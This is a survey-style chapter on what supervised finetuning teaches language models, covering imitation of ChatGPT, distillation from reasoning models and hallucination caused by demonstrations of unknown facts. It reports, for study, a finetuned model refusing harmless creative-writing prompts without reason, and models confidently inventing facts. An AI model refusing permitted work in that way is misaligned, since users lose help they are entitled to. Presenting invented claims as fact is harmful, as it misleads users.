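Some shortcuts may be removable after training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, split the change that finetuning made to a model's weights into components and kept only the largest. On a dataset of online comments, this made the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut up to five times smaller and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points.

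### Base models ahead on school mathematics

If finetuning teaches mainly format, a base model might do as well as its finetuned version once the format stops mattering. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight such pairs and found some base models far ahead. These are four of the pairs on GSM8K, the school mathematics test:

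| Model | No examples: base | No examples: finetuned | Eight examples: base | Eight examples: finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without examples, the base model won in seven of the eight pairs. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the base and finetuned models won four each. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the finetuned models rely on particular prompting patterns more than on reasoning.

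A large part of the gap probably comes from how the models were tested. Each model had 20 tries at a problem and got credit if any try was right. The base models began each try with a different first token, so their solutions varied. The finetuned models were sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power. A token that is normally twice as likely as another becomes about a million times as likely, so their 20 tries were nearly identical.

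If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tries is correct is 1 − 0.7^20, or 99.9%, but the chance stays at 30% if all 20 tries are copies of one.

The finetuned models also had to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format, while the base models could write freely and have another model pick out the answer. Finetuned Qwen3 14B can't have learned arithmetic from eight examples, so its rise from 67.0% to 97.4% suggests that the first prompt kept it from using an ability it already had.

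A model given 20 varied tries can also succeed by guessing. On a test of medical calculations, the smallest base model, with 0.6 billion weights, got 93% of the diagnostic scores right and 5% of the dates. Many diagnostic scores are small whole numbers. If there are ten possible values, random guessing will find the right one within 20 tries 88% of the time.

When each model gets only one try, the order can reverse. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the finetuned version of Gemma 2 9B solved 86.5% of its GSM8K problems, while the base model solved 50% with no examples and 76% with three. This agrees with much of the earlier evidence that base models have the skill but use it less reliably. Munjal and colleagues' results don't show that finetuning makes models worse at mathematics.

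### A test that separates following from guessing

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, use a design that avoids most of these problems. They keep the input and answer format the same and change only the instruction, so that a different answer becomes correct. For example, they ask for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test. They consider only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model can't fail by writing something else.

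Adding a guesser to this design makes the possible results easy to tell apart. Suppose a test has four options and a competent model knows the right one 90% of the time:

| | Picks the right option when asked for it | Picks the right option when asked for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 25% | 25% |
| Knows the task, ignores the instruction | 90% | 90% |
| Knows the task, follows the instruction | 90% | 3% |

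The last figure isn't zero because the model would normally get one question in ten wrong. On those questions, avoiding its normal answer gives it a one-in-three chance of picking the correct option.

To exclude questions the model can't answer, Farajidizaji and Raina calculate

failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions / questions answered correctly under the normal instruction

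They tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models on school reading questions and on film reviews, where the changed instruction asks for the opposite sentiment.

| Weights | Reading: normal accuracy | Reading: failure rate | Reviews: normal accuracy | Reviews: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
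| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

The smallest models nearly always did the usual task, whatever the instruction. The largest model mostly followed the changed instruction, but when asked to double the answer, it still failed on 17.7% of the problems in one arithmetic set.

The 9-billion-weight model's failure rates, 25% with four options and 50% with two, happen to match those of random guessing, but its normal accuracy rules out guessing. Each rate is an average over three wordings of the instruction. On the reviews, the rates varied so widely across wordings that the model must have followed some and largely ignored others.

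A tester can apply the same procedure to other tasks:

1. Choose inputs that the model already answers well, and write an instruction that makes a different answer correct. Changing the rules of a card game after training is a version of this.
2. Keep the answer format identical, and record how often the model breaks it separately from how often it is wrong.
3. Calculate what a guesser that knows only the format would score under each instruction, with the same number of tries as the model.
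4. Repeat the test with several wordings, and report the score for each.

Answers are also worth scoring in two ways, by letting the model write freely and by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, did both on a product-search task. When Qwen3-8B wrote freely, finetuning seemed to make it more sensitive to the wording of the instruction. The effect did not appear when Choi compared probabilities, even though more than 99.8% of the freely written answers were permitted ones.

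## Imitating ChatGPT: models that copied its style but not its accuracy

Errors in a fluent, well-organised answer are much harder to catch than a wrong label, which a program can detect. In early 2023, many developers finetuned small open models on ChatGPT's responses, which cost almost nothing to collect, and the results looked excellent. Vicuna's developers rated their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Some people in the industry concluded that companies like OpenAI would soon lose their advantage.

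In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitation models and tested them by asking people which answers they preferred and by counting correct answers.

### 150 million tokens of ChatGPT

The researchers hardly needed to query ChatGPT, because its users had already posted many conversations. About 50,000 dialogues came from ShareGPT, a website for sharing chats. Another 27,000 responses came from a research collection that compares ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 came from chatbots on Discord servers. The researchers finetuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. The largest dataset was about 240 times as long as InstructGPT's demonstrations.

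About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, on short programming problems, and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. On these tests, the imitation models scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower. Adding more ChatGPT data didn't improve the scores, and it soon stopped raising the crowd workers' ratings too.

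### Two answers about actor-critic methods

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are kinds of RL. REINFORCE lets a model act, adds up the reward that followed each action, and makes the action more likely in proportion to that total. The totals depend heavily on luck, so learning is noisy. An actor-critic method keeps the model that acts (the actor) and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. It then judges an action by the difference:

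advantage = reward that followed − reward the critic expected

Suppose two actions in the same situation bring rewards of 101 and 99. REINFORCE pushes the probability of both up by almost the same amount. If the critic predicts 100, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes the better action more likely and the worse one less likely.

ChatGPT wrote an opening paragraph, a numbered list of three changes and a closing summary. It correctly described the extra network and explained that using it reduces the variance of the updates.

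The imitation model also wrote an opening paragraph, a list of four differences and a closing summary. According to the list, REINFORCE uses a separate actor and a separate critic for each action, but it has only one actor and no critic. The third item contrasts two ways of learning "the policy and actor", although the policy is the actor, and the fourth again depends on REINFORCE having a critic. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate. That is slightly harsh, since the opening sentence is fair, but every claimed difference is wrong.

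Someone who had never studied RL would have no reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer. The imitation model's list is longer, and each item neatly contrasts the two methods.

### Why the judges missed the errors

To measure style, the researchers compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's. They also had ChatGPT answer the same prompts a second time, which shows roughly how close an imitation could get.

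| | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the imitation model's responses were almost as similar in style to ChatGPT's as two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt were to each other. The model had matched ChatGPT's tone within the first 20 million tokens of training data.

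Most crowd workers had neither the expertise nor the time to check the content. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd workers did. Programming prompts might have exposed more errors, but the researchers had removed them because crowd workers couldn't review code reliably.

The 70% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes ties. A worker who chose at random between "first", "second" and "equal" would rate the imitation model equal or better 67% of the time. The workers weren't simply guessing, since they gave higher ratings to models with more weights, but a small calculation shows how little such a test can reveal about accuracy. Suppose that a worker who sees no difference between two answers chooses at random. Suppose also that the imitation model makes a serious error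 on 30% of prompts where ChatGPT makes none, and that a worker who notices the error always prefers ChatGPT. Then

share equal or better = 2/3 × (1 − 0.30 × share of errors noticed)

| Errors noticed | Rated equal or better |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One in ten | 65% |
| Half | 57% |
| All | 47% |

An expert who notices every error lowers the score by twenty points, but a worker who notices one in ten lowers it by only two, which is less than the sampling error on 255 prompts (about three points).

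Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert judges and harder prompts. Accuracy also needs a separate test. Raghavendra and colleagues later found that GPT-4o strongly preferred the LIMA-trained model, although that model got far fewer mathematics problems right. Preference tests are still useful for qualities a reader can see. The imitation models stayed on task much better than the base models. They also wrote less toxic text, because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

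### Six thousand narrow examples

Imitation worked much better when it had a narrow target. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, such as one asking for the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). They showed ChatGPT five pairs at a time and had it write similar ones until they had 6,000. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself got 31%:

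| Finetuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The larger model made up 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT.

Most of the gain probably came from facts LLaMA already had and now produced more reliably, since six thousand questions cover very little of what the test might ask. Some of it may have come from format. Natural Questions counts only exact matches as correct, so a model that has learned to answer in full, friendly paragraphs can be marked wrong even when it knows the answer. The researchers suspect that conversational training conflicts with tests like this one. The drop from 20% to 15% therefore doesn't show that LLaMA forgot anything, and the gap between 15% and 27% probably overstates the difference in what the two versions know. Format is a weaker explanation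 for the flat results on MMLU, where the model saw five solved examples and only had to pick an option.

Increasing the base model from 7 to 13 billion weights added three points without finetuning and five points after either kind of finetuning. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should improve their base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. They think finetuning mostly teaches a model to draw on what it learned in pretraining, and that imitating a more knowledgeable model could do harm by training the weaker one to guess.

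### Borrowed phrases and padded answers

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) examined which words finetuning changes. The researchers had a finetuned model write a response, then gave the base model the text before each token and checked how highly it ranked the token the finetuned model had produced. If that token was among the base model's top three predictions, finetuning had changed little at that point.

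Researchers finetuned Llama 2 by adjusting either all its weights or only the small set that LoRA adds. LoRA mostly changed words near the start of sentences, such as "However" and "typically", and the base model would have written much of the rest anyway. Finetuning all the weights changed words throughout the response.

More extensive finetuning made the answers worse. GPT-4 judged a model finetuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples to be more factually accurate and more useful than one fully finetuned on 326,000. On medical questions, the LoRA model even beat a model fully finetuned on 52,000 medical examples.

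Copying a pattern was most harmful when the pattern required knowledge the model lacked. After full finetuning on LIMA's long forum answers, Llama 2 7B would begin with correct facts and then invent others to reach the expected length. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA responses and finetuned the model on the shorter versions. Its answers had less depth but were more accurate and helpful. On subjects the model knew well, long answers did no harm and were sometimes better.

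Many of the invented details came from the training data. Asked about the longest and shortest words in English, one model took parts of its answer from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human experts checked 1,000 false or useless phrases from fully finetuned models and traced 87% of them to a training example on a similar concept. They traced 13.9% of 500 phrases from models finetuned with LoRA.

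The experts judged these links by reading, so the percentages depend on what they counted as a similar concept. The comparison may also favor LoRA. Both methods used the same learning rate, and LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the LoRA models may have changed less partly because they learned less. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 did better than every model in the study, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to RL or to better and larger finetuning data. Their results are therefore evidence of problems with the public datasets of 2023 more than with finetuning in general.

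### Imitating the working as well as the answer

By early 2025, imitating the new reasoning models was producing large gains on tests with fixed right answers. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 samples from R1, with no RL. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 solutions, written by Google's Gemini. The table compares R1 and four models from the Qwen2.5 family, each with 32 billion weights. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

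| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| RL only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 solutions by Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| 800,000 samples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

An authoritative tone can't raise any of these scores. On AIME, the model trained on R1's samples solved nearly three times as many problems as the ordinary version, and also more than the version DeepSeek trained with over 10,000 steps of RL.

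Muennighoff and colleagues chose their thousand problems from a pool of 59,000. They removed every problem that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then drew from 50 subject areas, favouring problems with long solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. A random thousand from the pool gave 36.7% on AIME, while the whole pool gave 53.3%. With only 30 problems on the test, 53.3% is one more right answer than 50.0%, so the result can't settle whether the other 58,000 examples were useless. (Sun and colleagues, using R1's solutions, found clear gains beyond a thousand on harder problems.)

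Only 53.6% of Gemini's thousand solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues think Qwen had already learned to reason in pretraining and that finetuning activated the ability. Gudibande and colleagues held a similar view about knowledge, but Qwen had much more for finetuning to draw out.

These models also copied a style, but Li and colleagues' results suggested that this style can affect the answer. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled model often wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" on AIME problems, while a model trained only with RL almost never did. Word counts don't show that these words help, but Muennighoff and colleagues tested this directly. They blocked the marker that ends their model's reasoning and added the word "Wait" instead. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added word it reread the question,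 counted again and found three. Repeating this intervention raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30, and then the gains stopped.

### What had changed since 2023

The base models were much better. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 32B could solve 84% of MATH-500 before it was finetuned on a reasoning model's solutions. The starting model still limited the result. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that Qwen models finetuned on R1's samples scored 28.9% on AIME with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion.

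A reasoning trace gives a model more to learn from than a ChatGPT conversation, which usually shows only a finished answer. A model can copy that answer's form without seeing how to arrive at its content. A reasoning trace includes the intermediate steps, false starts and checks, and it also teaches the model to use far more computation on a problem. On competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking, while GPT-4o's whole responses averaged 711.

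The tasks were narrower and more suitable. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes datasets that consist mostly of mathematics and programming problems with checked solutions. These datasets resemble the 6,000 factual questions more than the broad collection of chats. A model can also work out the answer to a mathematics problem from things it knows, but it can't work out a date it never learned. The smallest R1 student illustrates the difference, since it beat GPT-4o on the mathematics problems in AIME by 28.9% to 9.3% but lost on the science questions in GPQA Diamond by 33.8% to 49.9%.

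The claim in the title *The False Promise* has therefore held up less well than the finding about facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* showed that models distilled from R1 could make up more facts than ordinary instruction-tuned models. All three conditions had changed at once, though, so these results can't show how much each contributed.

### The dispute over Chinese models

After R1 came out in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Even the lower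 figure is a thousand times the largest amount that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert thought too few to matter.

Sources disagree about how much training on US models' answers has helped Chinese developers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in November, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that the practice is common. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples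 for a Qwen model. But records of training data can't show how much worse the models would be without it.

Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that it mainly gives a model its first reasoning habits, especially in a new field, and that a long period of RL follows. RL requires the model's own attempts, which a teacher can't supply, and it accounts for a growing share of the final performance. He also argues that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also accepts that a frontier model's outputs help greatly in starting reasoning training, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) are less dismissive and call the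 influence "plausibly significant".

No one has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without the American outputs, which would be the best way to settle this. DeepSeek's experiments come closest. A model with 32 billion weights scored almost 26 points higher on AIME when trained to imitate R1 than when trained with RL alone. But when DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-weight base model using RL and no demonstrations, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost level with R1. On mathematics, at least, a teacher seems to help a small model much more than a large one. The OpenAI answers in its pretraining text also gave the large model some indirect help.

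## Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

Gudibande and colleagues suspected that imitating a more knowledgeable model trains a weaker one to guess. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that any demonstration can do this, even a correct one that a person wrote carefully.

As The Decoder reported, Schulman described a pretrained model as a store of facts, and finetuning as teaching it how to use that store. Suppose one demonstration pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from its store. Another demonstration pairs a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo with the answer "Solo". If the model has no information about that film, it learns to name a film anyway, so the demonstration teaches it to make things up even though the answer is true.

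The opposite mismatch, where the model knows a fact that the labeler doesn't, teaches the model to withhold what it knows. A labeler who doesn't know the film may write "I don't know" or a wrong title when the model could have given the right one. Labelers can't avoid either problem by being careful, because they can't tell which facts the model knows. The same is true when a stronger model writes the demonstrations, and Schulman predicted that small models finetuned on a larger one's answers would make up more facts.

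Goldberg (2023) describes two ways a model can learn from a demonstration of a fact it does not know. It may memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to invent answers. This argument applies only to questions the model must answer from memory. It can't explain why InstructGPT added more invented details to summaries than the demonstration-only model did, because in a summary the prompt supplies the facts.

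### Copying an expert who has hidden information

Leo Gao had described the same problem in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. When an expert acts on a fact that the learner can't see, the best imitation has to average over what the fact might be:

P(response) = Σ P(response | fact) × P(fact)

Here P(fact) is the learner's estimate, and P(response | fact) is the probability that the expert would write the response if the fact were true. Drawing a response from this sum is the same as picking a fact at random according to the learner's estimates, then writing what an expert who knew that fact would write. Suppose the learner assigns a 40% probability to a chemist having been born in Lyon, 35% to Paris and 25% to Lille (invented numbers), and the expert always states birthplaces without hedging. A perfect imitator writes "Lyon" 40% of the time and never says that it is unsure, because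 the expert never does.

A model trained to imitate an expert also copies how often the expert asks a question or looks something up, even if the model needs to do so far more often. This can happen even when no facts are hidden from the model. For example, a model that is worse than the expert at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator only as often as the expert did.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that a learner can go on to mistake its own guess for evidence. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model trained on records of these games, which don't include what the expert knew, sees each box opened half the time, always followed by a prize. When the model plays, it picks a box at random and then predicts

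P(prize | box 1) = 1

because every record that starts with box 1 ends with a prize. But seeing the expert open box 1 reveals where the prize is, and opening it without that knowledge reveals nothing. Ortega and colleagues mark the learner's own action with "do", a symbol from the mathematics of causation:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

Over many rounds the mistake can reinforce itself. Their next example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator has just tried machine 3 and lost. If it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with machine 1, change by a factor of

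(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 2

The first fraction shouldn't be there, because the imitator's own choice carries no information. Without it the factor is 1/3. Because the confused imitator includes that fraction, it becomes more confident in a machine each time it loses on it. In one run that Ortega and colleagues show, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, though machine 1 was the best.

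They apply the same reasoning to chatbots, whose earlier output becomes part of their context. A model that has guessed "Lyon" as a chemist's birthplace may then describe a childhood there, as if someone who knew the chemist had supplied the answer.

Unlike Ross and Bagnell's compounding errors, which shrink as the imitation becomes more accurate, this bias remains however many demonstrations there are, because the expert had the hidden information in all of them. Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert correct the learner's own attempts, as in Ross and Bagnell's racing game. The expert must still be available for this, and Ortega and colleagues call learning from records alone an open problem. The bias matters less when the learner can observe most of what the expert knew. Schulman likewise thought that looking up and citing sources, as WebGPT did, would help.

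### Sorting questions by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of finetuning a model on facts it does not know. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions, such as where a person was born.

To find out what the model knew, they put each question into ten prompts, each with four different solved examples. From each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, making 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four grades:

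| Grade | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

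The researchers built training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown ones, and finetuned the model on each set for 50 epochs. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so a finetuned model could answer a test question only from what it had learned in pretraining. A lower score meant it was using that knowledge less well.

### Accuracy as the unknown facts sink in

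The models learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when a model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the others. It then fell as the model learned the rest. Across all the training sets, a simple equation describes the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share fitted) − 8.3 × (unknown share fitted)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. For a set that is half known and half unknown, it gives:

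| | Known share fitted | Unknown share fitted | Accuracy from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the known half | 0.5 | 0 | 40.6% |
| Both halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 36.4% |

Measured accuracy on this set was 43.0% at the best epoch and 38.8% after all 50. The equation's estimates are about two points too low in both cases, but they match the 4.2-point fall.

The accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell much more, from 37.5% at its best epoch to 25.8% at the end. On highly known questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

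Stopping at the best epoch avoids most of this harm. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at the best epoch but prevented most of the later decline. Early stopping is harder to use when a training set mixes many tasks, since each task may have a different best epoch. It can also conflict with other goals, such as improving human ratings. OpenAI trained its demonstration-only model for 16 epochs because people's ratings kept improving, but the best epoch for ratings may not be the best for facts.

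Training only on highly known questions wasn't the best choice either. It gave 40.5% accuracy at the best epoch, compared with 43.6% for maybe-known questions. The model trained on the maybe-known set did better mainly because it was better at recalling facts it was unsure of. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that finetuning teaches more than style or format, since the choice of facts affects how well a model uses what it knows.

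In ordinary finetuning, a model may never learn some of its training examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, found that models still failed on about 15% of their training examples after the training loss had settled, and identified missing background knowledge as one of five causes.

### Where "I don't know" has to go

A model that can't recall an answer can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this a "blind guess". In demonstration finetuning, the best blind guess gives each response a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples.

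In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was finetuned separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the familiar questions still used all four letters, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both finetuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, and the model trained on the second moved towards half B and half C.

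If a model's wrong answers mirror the training responses to unfamiliar examples, a developer can replace those responses with "I don't know". Kang and colleagues did this with trivia questions, and the model abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. Another model, trained on just as many "I don't know" responses but without matching them to unfamiliar questions, abstained about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer. A developer therefore has to find out what the model knows before writing the demonstrations, for example by sampling its answers.

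Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their half-and-half set. They report how many questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right, which works out as follows for the whole test:

| Response to unknown training questions | Epoch | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
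| True answer | Last | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Last | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers and most of the damage from long training. It also lowered the share of right answers by nearly seven points at the best epoch.

Schulman's own proposal was to demonstrate expressions of uncertainty and then use RL to teach the model when to use them. The result depends on the scores. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is

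2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When "I don't know" earns 0, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 0.6. When it earns −3, the same as a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. On unfamiliar questions, the models abstained under the first rule and guessed under the second. Goldberg points out that RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so a developer may need some demonstrations first. The same difficulty arises with tool calls.

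Reward models can make blind guesses too. If one trains on true statements that it has no means of checking, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues found this when they trained a reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. They then trained another on answers from Llama 2, the model they were finetuning, whose claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false. This reward model was more sceptical, and RL with it worked better:

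| Share of stated facts that were true | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only on demonstrations described a small yellow dog and its owner. The one trained with the sceptical reward model said only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

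### Guessing and forgetting

Schulman's argument predicts that a model will invent answers to questions it can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that the model also gave wrong answers to questions it had previously been able to answer, which a habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause.

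They first reproduced the effect with a small Qwen model. Its accuracy on highly known questions reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed high.

They then taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning a million name-like places lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4. The drops should have been similar if the model were only learning to answer regardless of what it knew, and the number of facts should have mattered most if it were running out of capacity. With 10,000 places, the drop was larger when the model's internal representation of the new names was closer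 to that of real cities, ranging from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for the name-like places.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning new facts interferes with similar facts the model already knows. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer for Milan a little towards Greece. Enough of these shifts can make the model answer "Greece" instead of "Italy".

One of their remedies is to update only the attention layers. The model then learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the known facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. For developers who want the new facts as well, they trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and added a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities:

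loss = next-token loss + difference from the frozen copy's predictions

With this penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. On 15,000 ordinary demonstrations from Alpaca, the method also reduced the loss of known facts from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers less helpful.

Experiments on small models trained from scratch also point to interference. In *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), models first learned the biographies of one group of invented people and then trained on those of a second group. Their knowledge of the first group collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the second. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. When tested on people they had never seen, the models gave confident wrong answers as soon as they began to learn facts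 about individuals, during the first round of training. Demonstrations can therefore strengthen an existing tendency to guess.

Interference between similar facts and a general habit of guessing can both contribute to the harm. Gekhman and colleagues tested their models on kinds of question absent from finetuning, and found that learning where places are could make a model worse at saying who founded a company. The largest drop was 6 points, compared with 14 on the kinds of question used in training. Interference would explain why the drop was smaller on the absent kinds, and guessing could explain why it occurred at all.

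### Removing unknown claims from real demonstrations

Most demonstrations are longer than a trivia answer and mix known facts with unknown ones. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the responses in 3,468 demonstrations into single claims. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen3 4B, answered each twice. If the answers supported the claim often enough and seldom contradicted it, the researchers counted the claim as known. They then had the other model rewrite each response to remove the unknown claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little was left.

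About 79% of the factual claims were known. The finetuned models then wrote biographies of 500 people, which the researchers checked against Wikipedia:

| Training data | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Rewritten responses | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. But the model gave half as many supported claims and refused to write about half of the people. It sometimes refused without reason, including on 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following. Most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

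In another experiment, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of known claims among the factual claims they kept. All three training sets had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals:

| Known claims in training | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

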